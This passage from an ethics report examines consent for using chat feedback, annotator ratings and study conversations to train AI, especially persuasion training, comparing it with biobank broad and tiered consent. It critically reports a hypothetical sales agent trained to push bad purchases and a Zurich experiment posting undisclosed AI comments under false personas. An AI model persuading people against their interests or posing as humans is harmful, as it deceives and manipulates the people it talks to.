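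People do accept burdens in return for useful services, so the reply that users of a free service should expect to give something back has some force. But to agree to such an exchange, users need some idea of what they are giving, which includes the use of their data. Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, observes that commerce tolerates more concealment than medicine or research. A seller may hide the lowest price she would take and boast a little about her goods, but she may not deceive buyers about critical features. A company that treats its users as customers can't call the use of their data a minor detail, because it is the main thing they give in return for the service.

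Users also have little power to negotiate. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the German competition authority's 2019 decision against Facebook, which was free to use and made money from targeted advertising based on users' data. To use Facebook, people also had to let it collect their data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. The authority ruled that this abused Facebook's dominant position, and Facebook appealed. The case was about data collection, not persuasion training, but it shows why continuing to use a free service is weak evidence that someone accepts every term.

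The exchange argument is stronger for annotators. They sell their work for money, and workers don't usually control what a buyer does with the product. But even a buyer that pays an annotator misleads her if its instructions describe the task as making an assistant more helpful when it already plans to use her ratings against people like her.

People can expect technology companies to exploit data without knowing that their own ratings train sales agents, so this general expectation wouldn't support a company's argument that the use is obvious. If people did know, the company would have less to explain, because Millum and Bromwich don't require anyone to disclose what the other person can be assumed to know. Dougherty also points out that a fraud doesn't become consensual because it is common and people have learned to expect it.

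The remaining reply is that nobody can foresee what a model will learn. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who records audiobooks and whose voice could then appear in political endorsements or financial advice. They argue that general statements about "training AI models" fall far short of letting people judge such risks. They are pessimistic about consent itself, because even a detailed notice would leave out most of what a generative model might produce.

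Millum and Bromwich compare two trials of a drug with risks A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B, discloses both, and warns that there may be unknown risks. The participant's consent is valid. In the second, the researcher also knows about C but discloses only A and B, with the same warning. Both participants understand the same information, but the second participant's consent is invalid because the researcher withheld a known risk.

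An AI company is in a similar position. It can't predict everything a model will write, so it can't list it all in a consent notice. But if it is rewarding the model for changing people's minds, it knows that and should say so in the notice, which takes only one sentence.

### When persuasion is a side effect

Much ordinary training isn't meant to make a model more persuasive, even when it has that effect, as it did with GPT-4o. Contributors who agreed to help train a better assistant agreed to that training, even though it could have unexpected effects. If the developer warned them that the training could have unknown effects and didn't hide any it knew about, an increase in persuasiveness resembles the unknown risks in Millum and Bromwich's first trial and doesn't invalidate their consent.

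Now that the GPT-4o comparison is public, a developer can no longer say that nobody had considered this side effect. It should tell future contributors about the risk if they would want to know, and make clear that persuasion is not the purpose. A possible side effect is easier to justify than an adverse aim because the developer can test for it and try to reduce it.

A company can turn persuasion from a side effect into an aim without changing the label on any conversation. Suppose it trains two versions of an assistant on ratings for helpfulness, then releases one because it talks more people into an expensive subscription. The company has selected for persuasion, even though its training software never rewarded a sale. If many of those customers don't need the subscription, the company has put the contributors' ratings to an adverse use, and the contributors' agreement to help make the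 assistant more helpful does not cover that choice.

### The people the model will talk to

Better disclosure could remove the objection in the four-step argument. A company might tell contributors plainly that it wants to train a sales agent to push people into bad purchases, offer them generous pay and let them refuse. Their consent could then be valid, but the agent would be just as harmful to its customers.

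This kind of consent waives only the contributor's own rights, so it can release a company from its duties to her but not from its duties to people who later use the model. Even if the people behind all 56,283 conversations had agreed with full knowledge of the purpose, the million listeners in the calculation would still not have consented.

People also can't protect themselves by refusing to contribute. In the UK experiments, giving a model personal information about the listener made it only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that developers can use volunteers' conversations to learn how to persuade people who refused to take part. A company could train its sales agent entirely on conversations with well-paid, fully informed volunteers and then use it on customers who would never have volunteered. Those customers would need protection from the company that runs the agent even though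 the volunteers had consented.

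## What users, annotators and study participants are told today

Chatbot companies explain what they do with users' conversations mainly in privacy policies, which few people read. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines what six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) tell their users. By some estimates, these six have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers found 28 documents by starting with each company's main policy as of May 2025, following the links in it, and opening an account with each chatbot to see what a new user would be shown. One researcher classified each document's statements about collecting, keeping and sharing data, and another checked the result. Because it focuses on how companies handle data, the study is better evidence about whether they train on conversations than about what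 they train their models to do.

### Training by default

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot, where Amazon reserves the right to use interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta.

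Anthropic used to train only on the chats of users who had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats by default and let users opt out. In its 2026 training summary, however, Anthropic refers to users choosing to allow training. Either the company has changed the arrangement again, or it counts accepting a default setting as a choice.

Business customers get the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the organisation explicitly opts in. King and colleagues found the same division across the industry. Businesses get this protection automatically, while ordinary users have to ask for it and may not be able to get it, so asking for consent first is evidently practical when the customer has bargaining power.

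Defaults matter because most people don't change them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) cites a survey of 211 users of conversational AI in which only 7% had opted out of training. Many misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do. The other 93% may include people who are happy to help and people who have never seen the setting, and a company can't tell them apart from an unchanged setting alone.

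The label on the switch can also discourage users from turning it off. OpenAI called its setting "Improve the model for everyone" and told users that leaving it on made ChatGPT better for them and for everyone else. King and colleagues regard this as an appeal to guilt, since a user who turns it off seems to be letting other people down.

Some of the data comes from children, who can't legally consent. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only for teenagers who had opted in.

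The longer a company keeps a conversation, the more time it has to think of new uses for it. King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though users could choose a shorter or longer period, and for three years if human reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Most of these periods would be long enough for the relabelling in the road-charge example, which happened after a year.

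### Long policies that keep changing

Users have to look in several places to find out what companies do with their chats. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, including four pages of frequently asked questions. In nearly every case, a company's secondary documents described practices that were missing from its main policy. Even then, they could not tell when companies separate chats from users' identities, or whether companies train on everything a chatbot stores about a user.

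Tao and colleagues studied how these policies have changed. They used an internet archive to recover 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 AI companies in five countries, up to August 2025, and collected 115 supporting documents. They used software to match each sentence with the most similar one in the previous version, then classified the resulting 3,463 edits by hand. They found that AI companies' policies were about 54% longer than those for older kinds of software, required college-level reading skills and remained highly vague. Companies often revised their policies when launching products. They also revised them in response to regulators, though usually after a delay.

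OpenAI went through 22 policy versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months. xAI's nine versions averaged 5,646 words, twice the length of OpenAI's. Few users could keep up with documents that long at that pace. According to King and colleagues, most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, which contain much of the detail on training.

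These findings make it harder to argue that users had a fair chance to learn the facts and chose not to take it. Dawn, in Bromwich and Millum's example, skipped part of a single readable form, while a chatbot user may have to find half a dozen documents and check them again in a few months.

### The stated purposes

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated 13 March 2026) states that sharing content "helps our models become more accurate and better at solving your specific problems" and also improves their general capabilities and safety. A user who reads this could reasonably take the benefit to her as the purpose of the training.

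The formal wording in OpenAI's privacy policy for Korea, dated 1 April 2026, is broader: "we may use Content you provide us to improve our Services" (OpenAI, 2026). The policy gives training the models behind ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI says it may also remove identifying details from personal data and use the result for research and new features.

Other companies used similar language in the documents that King and colleagues collected in 2025. Google warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want it to use to "improve our products, services, and machine-learning technologies". Anthropic reserved the right to process data in aggregated or de-identified form to "conduct research, study user behavior, and train our AI models". Meta said it used posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages.

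None of these statements mentions persuasion or rules it out. Even a user who read them carefully would have no particular reason to think their feedback might be used to train a sales agent.

Some recent policies do mention advertising. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* says the company uses personal data to personalise the ads that people on its Free and Go plans see, and to measure how effective those ads are. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* includes a similar statement about personalisation. OpenAI promises in its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* that it doesn't sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

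That promise covers who may see the conversations, but a company can train a persuasive model on them without showing them to anyone outside. In the EU policy, OpenAI also says it could receive information about what a user buys from its advertisers. A purchase after an ad is the commercial equivalent of a change of mind after a conversation, so a developer would want records of both the ad and the purchase to train a model to sell. Holding such records doesn't show that OpenAI trains models on them, and the company may need them only to count sales.

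Microsoft came closer to describing this kind of training. In a 2025 statement quoted by King and colleagues, it listed "interactions with ads on Microsoft" among the data it used for AI training, along with data from Bing, MSN and Copilot. A click on an ad shows that a message got someone to act. Microsoft did not specify what the models learned from the clicks, which could be something harmless, such as how to recognise what an ad is about.

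### What a thumbs-up permits

Opting out of training does not necessarily cover feedback. Anthropic treats feedback and permission to train as separate routes into its training data, so a user who has refused training in her settings can still make a conversation available for training by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath it. The click also extends that conversation's storage period from 30 days to five years.

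OpenAI has applied a similar exception to ChatGPT. In 2025 it told users on its help pages that if they rated a response, it could train on the entire conversation, even if they had opted out. For companies that use its models through a programming interface, feedback explicitly counts as opting in. A customer who sends feedback in the Playground, a page for trying out models, agrees to share data that OpenAI would otherwise not use for training.

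There is a reasonable case for the exception. Someone who rates an answer is deliberately sending the company feedback, and the company can't learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing what went wrong. That is a good reason to use the conversation to fix the answer, but a much weaker reason to train on it for any purpose, particularly when the user has already opted out in her settings. A single click overrides that choice, and she may not remember the exception when she clicks.

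The terms don't always make the status of a rating clear. OpenAI's privacy policy of 2 September 2026 classifies submitting feedback on a response as "usage data", along with a user's time zone and device type. The training permission in the Korean policy applies to "Content". A user who has opted out of training on her content might reasonably wonder whether the opt-out covers her ratings.

King and colleagues also recorded which sources of training data each company disclosed. They found a clear statement about user feedback only at Anthropic and Google. They classified OpenAI's documents as silent or ambiguous, although OpenAI has used thumbs ratings in training. If researchers looking for such a statement could miss the help pages or find them unclear, ordinary users often will too.

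### What annotators learn about the end use

The detailed instructions annotators receive concern how to do the task, such as whether to prefer the shorter or the more accurate of two answers. Annotators can do this well without knowing who will buy their ratings or what the ratings will train. The buyer and the vendor decide how the ratings will be used, so an annotator may learn of the use only if one of them tells her.

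For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers about their part in AI development. The paper uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a chance to refuse. The interviews contain several examples.

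A paid content moderator whom the researchers call Fiona didn't realise that her decisions were training an AI system. At the interview, her employer showed her samples and said the job might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch material from a war in her home country and had no way to withdraw from it. Neither the samples nor the contract she had signed prepared her for this material or described what her decisions would be used to build.

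Katie, another interviewee, labelled data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. She stopped when one task was to tag photographs of border crossings, because she realised her work could serve something she disagreed with. She later campaigned for data workers' rights. Katie also said that most workers click the button and start the task rather than read a long consent document, because they aren't paid for the time spent reading.

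In Katie's case the photographs gave a clue to their possible use, but persuasion training might offer no such clue. An annotator who chooses the more convincing of two replies about pensions sees the same screen whether the buyer wants to make a model more persuasive, test how persuasive it already is or teach it to recognise manipulation. Unless the buyer tells her, she can't know which project she is helping.

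Annotators can be told more and given more choice. Falen, a mental health specialist, annotates therapy sessions for a company that builds tools for therapists. She knows what the model is for, approves of it, and can ask for a different session when one is too distressing. Her expertise probably gives her more bargaining power than most annotators have, but telling her the purpose doesn't seem to have made the work impractical.

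These interviews show what can happen but don't measure how common it is. Ajmani and colleagues spoke to only a few data workers and recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, which may attract people with complaints. None of the cases involved training a model to persuade.

Annotators who know how their data will be used may still have little freedom to refuse. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that xAI had required some of its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to supply recordings of their faces and voices for training its companion avatars. The workers had to sign a release giving the company a perpetual licence, and xAI described the recordings as a job requirement. The staff knew enough about the project that some objected, but they had to weigh their objections against keeping their jobs. Annotators who were plainly told about persuasion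 training would be in the same position if they lost their work for declining.

### The participants in the UK persuasion study

The people whose conversations trained the persuasion reward model had more protection than most users or annotators. Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from a departmental ethics committee at Oxford, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute, and the committee on human subjects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They report that all participants gave informed consent. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and could leave after two exchanges with the model and still receive the fixed fee.

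Before starting, participants read a consent form explaining that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. The researchers reproduce the survey questions, the models' instructions and the debriefing in their supplement, but they give no other details of the consent form, so readers can't tell whether it mentioned training.

The question matters because the researchers seem to have planned the training in advance. Participants in the first experiment had two conversations, and the researchers describe the second as collecting data for persuasion training. Unlike the company in the road-charge example, they therefore probably knew of this use when they asked for consent. If so, Millum and Bromwich's standard would favour disclosing it.

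During the conversations, the models had instructions not to reveal that their goal was to persuade. Researchers often conceal a study's aim when knowing it would change participants' behaviour, and explain it afterwards. In a fairly frank debriefing, the researchers told participants that an AI had written the messages and that the study measured whether it could change their political views. They added that they worried about people using such models for political persuasion and hoped the research would help make the models safer. Participants could withdraw their responses by sending in their Prolific ID.

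The debriefing did not mention that the conversations would be used to train a model to persuade other people. Participants deciding whether to withdraw therefore knew the aim of the conversation they had just finished, but not that it would be used for this training.

Besides the change in the participant's opinion, the researchers trained the reward model to predict whether she would give the latest message a thumbs-up, what she would write next, and how she would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. They added these predictions mainly to stop the model from learning accidental patterns. They also attached the personal details described earlier to about half of the training conversations. They trained the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a company outside the research team processed the material, although by default OpenAI does not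 train its own models on customers' data from its business products.

The researchers published their code and aggregated data but withheld the conversation logs to protect participants' privacy. This also makes it harder for others, such as a sales company, to train their own reward models on the conversations.

Many participants might well have agreed if the researchers had asked, since the purpose was to measure a danger, not to sell anything. But that is also a reason to ask, because disclosure would probably have deterred few volunteers.

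### Experiments on r/ChangeMyView

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, produce persuasion data without joining any study. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes her mind, she awards its writer a mark called a delta. The forum's archive is therefore a large collection of arguments in which members have labelled the ones that changed their minds.

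Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its members. Some accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used a model to guess personal details such as age, gender and politics from the member's earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

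An ethics committee had reviewed this project too. According to the university, the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

Both the Zurich and the UK researchers had been through ethical review, and both hid their aim to persuade until the conversations were over. The UK participants had agreed to be in a study, could expect to talk to an AI, and learned the aim at the end, whereas the forum's members had agreed only to argue with one another. Ethical review gave the forum's members very little protection because the researchers could ignore the committee's most important advice.

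OpenAI has used the same forum less intrusively. The system card for its o3-mini model, a document on the model's abilities and risks published in January 2025, describes a persuasion test built on r/ChangeMyView. Models wrote replies to members' posts, and human raters compared how persuasive these were with replies that members had written. The models' replies never appeared on the forum, so OpenAI deceived nobody there. This was also a test rather than training, and it measured persuasiveness as a risk. Still, OpenAI used members' replies as the standard for judging its models' persuasiveness, and nobody had asked the members.

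Forum members who dislike such uses have few options. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed, knew that developers were training language models on her platform's content. She felt that she could either leave a community that mattered to her or put up with the training. She insisted that continuing to moderate should not count as consent.

### The three groups compared

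| Group | What they are told | What they can refuse | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | That the company may use their chats to improve its services and train models. Some policies mention advertising, but the purposes quoted above do not mention persuasion. | Training on their chats, if the company offers an opt-out. Clicking a feedback button may override it. | The company itself. Regulators may step in, usually afterwards. |
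| Annotators | How to do the task. Some also know what the product is for, while others don't know that they are training AI. | Individual tasks in some jobs, often at the cost of pay. Refusing may put the job itself at risk. | The buyer and the vendor, who mainly check the quality of the work. |
| Study participants | In the UK study, that they might talk to an AI and, afterwards, that it had tried to persuade them. The debriefing did not mention training. | Taking part at all, continuing the conversation, and leaving their responses in the study. | An ethics committee, before the study begins, though its advice may not be binding. |

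## Broad consent to many later uses

Chatbot users typically give permission once, when they accept the terms, and the company then decides how to use their feedback. Biobanks also tend to ask donors only once. Many ethicists defend the biobanks' approach because donors agree to a limited kind of research and a committee continues to review new studies long after the donation.

Specific consent is permission for one described study or use. If a donor gives blood for a diabetes study, researchers have to ask her again before using it to study asthma. Blanket consent is permission for any future use, without limits or review. Broad consent is one permission for a described range of future uses, with continuing ethical review. A donor might agree to research on common diseases, and a committee would later decide whether the asthma study fits that description and is worth doing.

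Not everyone uses the terms this way. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, found no common standard for where broad consent ends and consent without restrictions begins. *‘It is an entrustment’*, an article on biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, defines broad consent as covering future research of any kind, provided that appropriate governance is in place. Under that definition the donor rules nothing out, so her protection depends entirely on the people who review the studies. Slides from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) list three components of broad consent: the initial permission, a process for approving later research, and continuing communication with donors wherever feasible.

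### What the Common Rule requires people to be told

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, allows broad consent for storing identifiable information or biological samples and using them in later research. Section 46.116(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists in detail what that consent must include. The rule applies mainly to federally supported research, so it doesn't govern most of what AI companies do with feedback, but it is a useful standard for comparison.

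Researchers must tell people about foreseeable risks, expected benefits and confidentiality, and explain that they can refuse or stop without penalty. They must also describe what they will store, how long they may keep and use it, whether they might share it, and what types of institution might do research with it. The storage period can be indefinite. They must tell people whom to contact with questions, and that they might not receive results relevant to their own health. Where appropriate, researchers must also say whether samples may be used for commercial profit and whether the research might include sequencing a donor's whole genome.

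The form must also describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the permission to cover the later studies. A form about diabetes and its complications would probably cover a later study of kidney damage in diabetics, but not a study of schizophrenia. This test is easier to apply than Dougherty's view of consent because it doesn't require finding out what each donor considers a deal breaker, but it gives less protection to donors with unusual objections.

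The other requirement, a warning, partly makes up for this. If donors won't receive details of specific studies, researchers must tell them so, and must also tell them that they might have chosen not to consent to some of those studies. A donor who signs after reading this has knowingly accepted the chance of an unwelcome study within the described range. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, though, the warning would not excuse a researcher who already planned an objectionable study and didn't disclose it.

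An ethics committee may not omit or alter any of these elements. If someone refuses broad consent, the committee can't waive consent to let researchers use their identifiable material. Users who opt out of AI training have had weaker protection, since clicking a feedback button can override their refusal.

The list applies only to identifiable material, which leaves an important gap for feedback data. In ordinary studies, the Common Rule lets researchers tell participants that their data may be stripped of identifiers and reused without further consent. A conversation that changed someone's mind is almost as useful for persuasion training without that person's name. The list also covers only what people are told, so a biobank needs a separate arrangement for continuing review.

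### The case for asking once

The best-known defence of broad consent is *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013), by Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg. They compare it with dynamic consent, in which donors stay in contact with the biobank, learn of new uses and can change their choices. They worry that this contact could encourage the "therapeutic misconception", the mistaken belief that research is part of a person's own medical care. They also object that dynamic consent shifts ethical review from competent committees to individual donors, who are poorly placed to judge a study's design or its risks to other people.

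Asking donors about every study could also burden them. The Ethics Blog (2013), a research ethics blog from Uppsala University, points out that hundreds of thousands of people would have to keep up with research on samples they gave decades ago, while researchers could come and go as they pleased. Suppose a biobank has 500,000 donors and approves 300 studies a year. It would have to send 150 million requests a year, nearly one a day to each donor. Most donors would soon stop reading the requests, and agreeing out of habit would not protect them.

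Steinsbekk and colleagues accept that broad consent could be improved by borrowing some of the communication methods proposed for dynamic consent. Their defence of broad consent therefore applies to a biobank that reviews studies competently and keeps donors informed after they sign. It doesn't support an organisation that asks for consent once and does neither.

Another common argument is that the main risk to donors is a leak of their information, which depends more on a biobank's security than on which study uses the data. Wiertz and Boldt reply that this reduces self-determination to avoiding harm, when it also includes deciding which research purposes to support. They give more weight to the argument that medical progress is a public good and that asking for consent to every study would obstruct it. That argument might support using feedback data to train a model to give better medical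 advice, but a company could hardly use it to justify training a sales agent.

### Donors who object to the purpose

Researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe for diabetes research, using a consent that covered any "behavioral/medical" research. Members of the tribe were offended and angry when they later learned that researchers had also used the blood to look for genetic causes of schizophrenia. The wording arguably covered schizophrenia, but people who gave blood for diabetes research had little reason to expect it.

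*The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) uses the case to explain what it calls non-welfare interests, which are moral, religious or cultural concerns about how researchers use a donation, rather than concerns about the donor's safety or privacy. According to the paper, the schizophrenia research arguably would not have harmed the Havasupai if they had never found out about it. But the tribe cared deeply about it and might have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

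This idea applies well to feedback data. A contributor may refuse because she doesn't want to take part in what the company is doing. That is a non-welfare interest, and removing her name from the data doesn't satisfy it.

De Vries and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in June 2014 to find out how common such concerns are. They analysed answers from 1,599 people, about 60% of those contacted. Respondents read about an imaginary biobank that would ask for permission once, after which a committee would check that each study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. The researchers called this "blanket consent", but the committee's role makes it closer to what this report calls broad consent.

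At first, 68% were willing to donate. The researchers then asked everyone whether they would still donate if scientists might use their samples in each of seven kinds of research, presented in random order.

| Possible use of the samples | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| No particular use mentioned | 68% |
| Stem cells carrying the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs for transplant | 64.2% |
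| The evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might require developing such weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for commercial companies | 55.2% |
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

No single use deterred more than about a fifth of the sample, but different people objected to different uses. Of the 1,083 respondents who were willing at first, 762 became unwilling in at least one scenario. The other 321, about 20% of everyone who answered, were willing at the start and in all seven scenarios. A biobank could truthfully report that most people accept almost any given use, even though most of its donors would refuse at least one.

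The survey may exaggerate the problem. Before the scenarios, respondents read that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs, which encouraged them to look for objections. The biobank was also imaginary, and the researchers acknowledge that people's answers about hypothetical situations don't always match what they do. The scenarios were realistic, however. According to The Conversation's *Americans want a say in what happens to their donated blood*, a biobank researcher had confirmed that scientists could do all of this research with donated samples or the associated data.

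An internet survey of 683 Michigan residents by Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner found a milder effect. Hearing about morally troubling projects made fewer people willing to donate and made those still willing less confident in their decision, but more than 85% would still have given broad consent. A 2025 survey, *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, found much more resistance. Respondents learned that researchers might use their cells to grow brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue. Only 15% would donate to an institution that used broad consent, 36% would not, and 37% answered that it depended. People in the last group most often said they wanted to know more about the nature and purpose of the research.

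People's opinion of broad consent also depends on the alternatives. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that 44% of the same American respondents found one-time permission unacceptable, and 43% rejected being asked about every study. Versions that added a caution about moral concerns, easy access to information with a chance to withdraw, or a list of research the donor could exclude were each unacceptable to fewer people, between 28% and 35%. *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* (Domaradzki and Pawlikowski, 2019) reviews 61 studies and reports large differences between groups. In a European survey, 67% preferred narrow consent and 24% broad consent, while 60% of Canadian leukaemia patients preferred broad consent. Patients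 may have more reason to want research to move quickly.

None of this research asked about training AI to persuade, and De Vries and colleagues warn that reactions to their seven scenarios can't predict reactions to others. The closest scenario, commercial profit, reduced willingness by about 13 percentage points and troubled people across the political spectrum. Using donors' own conversations to sell products might trouble more people, or it might trouble fewer because a chat may feel less personal than blood.

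### Insurers and embryo scoring at UK Biobank

UK Biobank has a stated purpose and a system of review, so it is a better test of broad consent than an organisation with neither. Its consent form describes research to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and to promote health throughout society. But Barn (2025) argues in *Consent and its discontents* that participants had not agreed to some later uses.

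Insurance companies are one of Barn's main examples. UK Biobank approved projects in which insurers used its data to train systems that predict disease risk. But the information leaflet had described companies as "looking for new treatments", which could lead readers to think this was the only commercial use. The leaflet also promised that insurers would not receive any individual's information or test results. Many people seem to have understood this to mean that insurers couldn't use the data at all, but it ruled out only giving them identifiable data about individuals. A chatbot user could similarly misread OpenAI's promise not to share her conversations with advertisers.

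Barn also argues that insurers' work may fall outside UK Biobank's purpose, no matter how well participants understood the form. An insurer that can predict illness has a reason to charge high-risk people more or refuse to cover them. Before recruitment, some respondents to a consultation on UK Biobank's ethics framework raised concerns about research by the insurance industry.

UK Biobank defended these projects when newspapers reported on them in 2023. It said participants had agreed to health-related research in the public interest by approved researchers from all types of academic and commercial organisations, and that the leaflet and consent form had made this clear. It added that measuring the risk of a disease more accurately was plainly health-related and in the public interest.

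This is a reasonable defence of the research itself, since nobody would be surprised to find a university studying the same risks, but it is a less convincing defence of companies doing that research. The Common Rule doesn't apply to UK Biobank, but it is a useful comparison because it requires a description of the types of institution as well as the types of research. A leaflet that mentioned insurers would have met that standard more clearly than one that mentioned only companies seeking treatments. However, Barn infers what participants believed mainly from the documents and the public outcry, not from asking them.

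Embryo scoring raises a different problem because the objectionable use came after the approved research. In 2015 a researcher obtained UK Biobank data to study the genetics of traits such as height and cognitive ability. He later co-founded Genomic Prediction, a company that screens embryos for couples having fertility treatment. It now scores embryos only for disease risk and regards height and cognitive ability as too controversial. But another company with approved access, Heliospect Genomics, reportedly told prospective customers that its methods could produce a gain of more than six IQ points.

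Barn doubts that participants would have expected or accepted this use. Barn criticises UK Biobank for replacing its independent ethics council with an in-house committee, and for a review process that people involved with the biobank have called "relatively permissive". But Barn is unsure that stricter review would have helped, because a committee can't easily foresee what someone will do with a finding years later. Barn thinks participants should at least be told that research may have unforeseen and objectionable uses.

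### What UK Biobank participants expect

Interviews with participants give a more favourable picture of broad consent. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 focus groups held with 94 UK Biobank participants between November 2022 and August 2023. The biobank wanted access to tissue that hospitals had stored as part of participants' medical records. An internal survey had found that about half of respondents didn't know their records might include tissue, and the regulator had advised that new consent might be necessary.

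In the focus groups, some participants had never thought about stored tissue but were happy for the biobank to use it. They considered another request for consent unnecessary and worried that repeated requests would slow research down. Several thought the biobank was better qualified than they were to decide which studies to allow, and one advised the researchers to "leave it up to them, it's their job". Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants see consent as the start of a relationship in which the biobank takes responsibility for acting ethically. Their findings also show that people can be surprised by a use without objecting to it.

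These participants were probably among UK Biobank's more engaged volunteers. A biobank staff member attended every group to answer questions afterwards, and some of the researchers work for the biobank. The discussions centred on tissue in medical records, so they don't show how people would react to insurers or embryo scoring.

Participants' trust also had conditions. They mentioned ethical review, regular communication and the right to withdraw, and one noted that the biobank had had no scandals. That is harder to say now, after reports of data breaches such as the April 2026 one described by the campaign group medConfidential (2026).

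AI companies can't assume that their users would trust them in the same way. Domaradzki and Pawlikowski cite a Scottish survey in which 97% of respondents trusted university hospitals but only 6% trusted for-profit organisations. Many people also join UK Biobank to help others, while a chatbot user who wants help with a tax form has no similar reason to let the company make decisions about her data.

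### An "improve our services" clause

An invented but typical clause might read, "We may use your content and feedback to improve our services." The following comparison applies the Common Rule's requirements, which were written for medical research, to feedback.

| What people must be told under the Common Rule | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable risks | Nothing |
| Expected benefits | A suggestion that the services will get better |
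| How far records stay confidential | Nothing |
| That they can refuse or stop without penalty | Nothing |
| Possible commercial profit from samples, where appropriate | Nothing explicit, although users know that most AI companies sell services |
| Types of research, in enough detail for a reasonable person to expect the later studies | A goal, but no types of use |
| What information is used, whether it may be shared, and with what types of institution | The information used, but nothing about sharing |
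| How long it may be stored and used | Nothing |
| That they won't hear about specific studies and might have refused some | Nothing |
| Whether they will receive results relevant to their health, and whether genome sequencing may take place | No close equivalent for most feedback |
| Whom to contact | Nothing |

The privacy policy around such a clause usually covers confidentiality, storage and contact details, and an opt-out setting may provide part of the right to refuse. But the statements of purpose that AI companies currently publish are nearly as general as this clause, so the most serious omissions are likely to remain. Users get no description that would lead them to expect persuasion training, and no warning that they might object to some of the uses.

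The clause is therefore much closer to blanket consent than to broad consent. It sets a limit, since a company could not easily rely on it to give conversations to a political party for the party's own model. But the company decides what its services are, so if it launches a sales agent next year, the same clause will appear to cover training one. No ethics committee has to approve the change, and the clause does not require the company to tell anyone. The imaginary biobank in the American survey offered more protection than this, and 44% of respondents still found its consent policy unacceptable.

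### Persuasion training under proper review

Broad consent could cover persuasion training if the request described it. A research institute might ask for permission to use conversations "to study how AI changes people's opinions, including by training models to be more persuasive". A reasonable person who read this would expect the institute to build a reward model that predicts changes of mind. They would not expect it to pass the reward model to an insurance company, so the permission wouldn't cover that. If the UK persuasion study's consent form had included such a sentence, it would clearly have covered the study's training.

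A committee that reviews uses of feedback data would need the authority to stop a project, which the University of Zurich's ethics committee lacked in the r/ChangeMyView experiment. The reviewers also shouldn't depend on the company for their jobs.

The committee would also have to consider what happens to a model after training, because UK Biobank's experience shows that an acceptable study can lead to a use that participants would reject. Later uses of a reward model can be easier to control than those of a genetic discovery, because a developer can keep the model private, whereas anyone can use a published finding. The committee could therefore approve the training on condition that the developer asks again before sharing the model or using it for another purpose. It would have less control over published methods, which other developers could apply to their own data.

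A committee that approves only uses likely to benefit society should reject adverse use, even if the consent form allows it. It might approve an openly identified chatbot that encourages vaccination, if the form mentioned health campaigns and the chatbot didn't exploit patients' fears. Political persuasion would be harder to judge, because committee members and contributors would disagree about which campaigns benefit society.

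Broad consent gives a contributor little choice on such questions. If the range of uses includes both vaccination and election campaigns, someone who wants to help with vaccination has to let the committee decide about elections too, or contribute nothing.

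## Tiered consent with separate permissions for separate purposes

Under tiered consent, contributors would accept or refuse each purpose on a menu at the start. A contributor could allow their feedback to be used for vaccination campaigns but not for election campaigns. Some biobanks offer similar menus, and researchers have tested how the options affect people's choices.

### Menus that biobanks use

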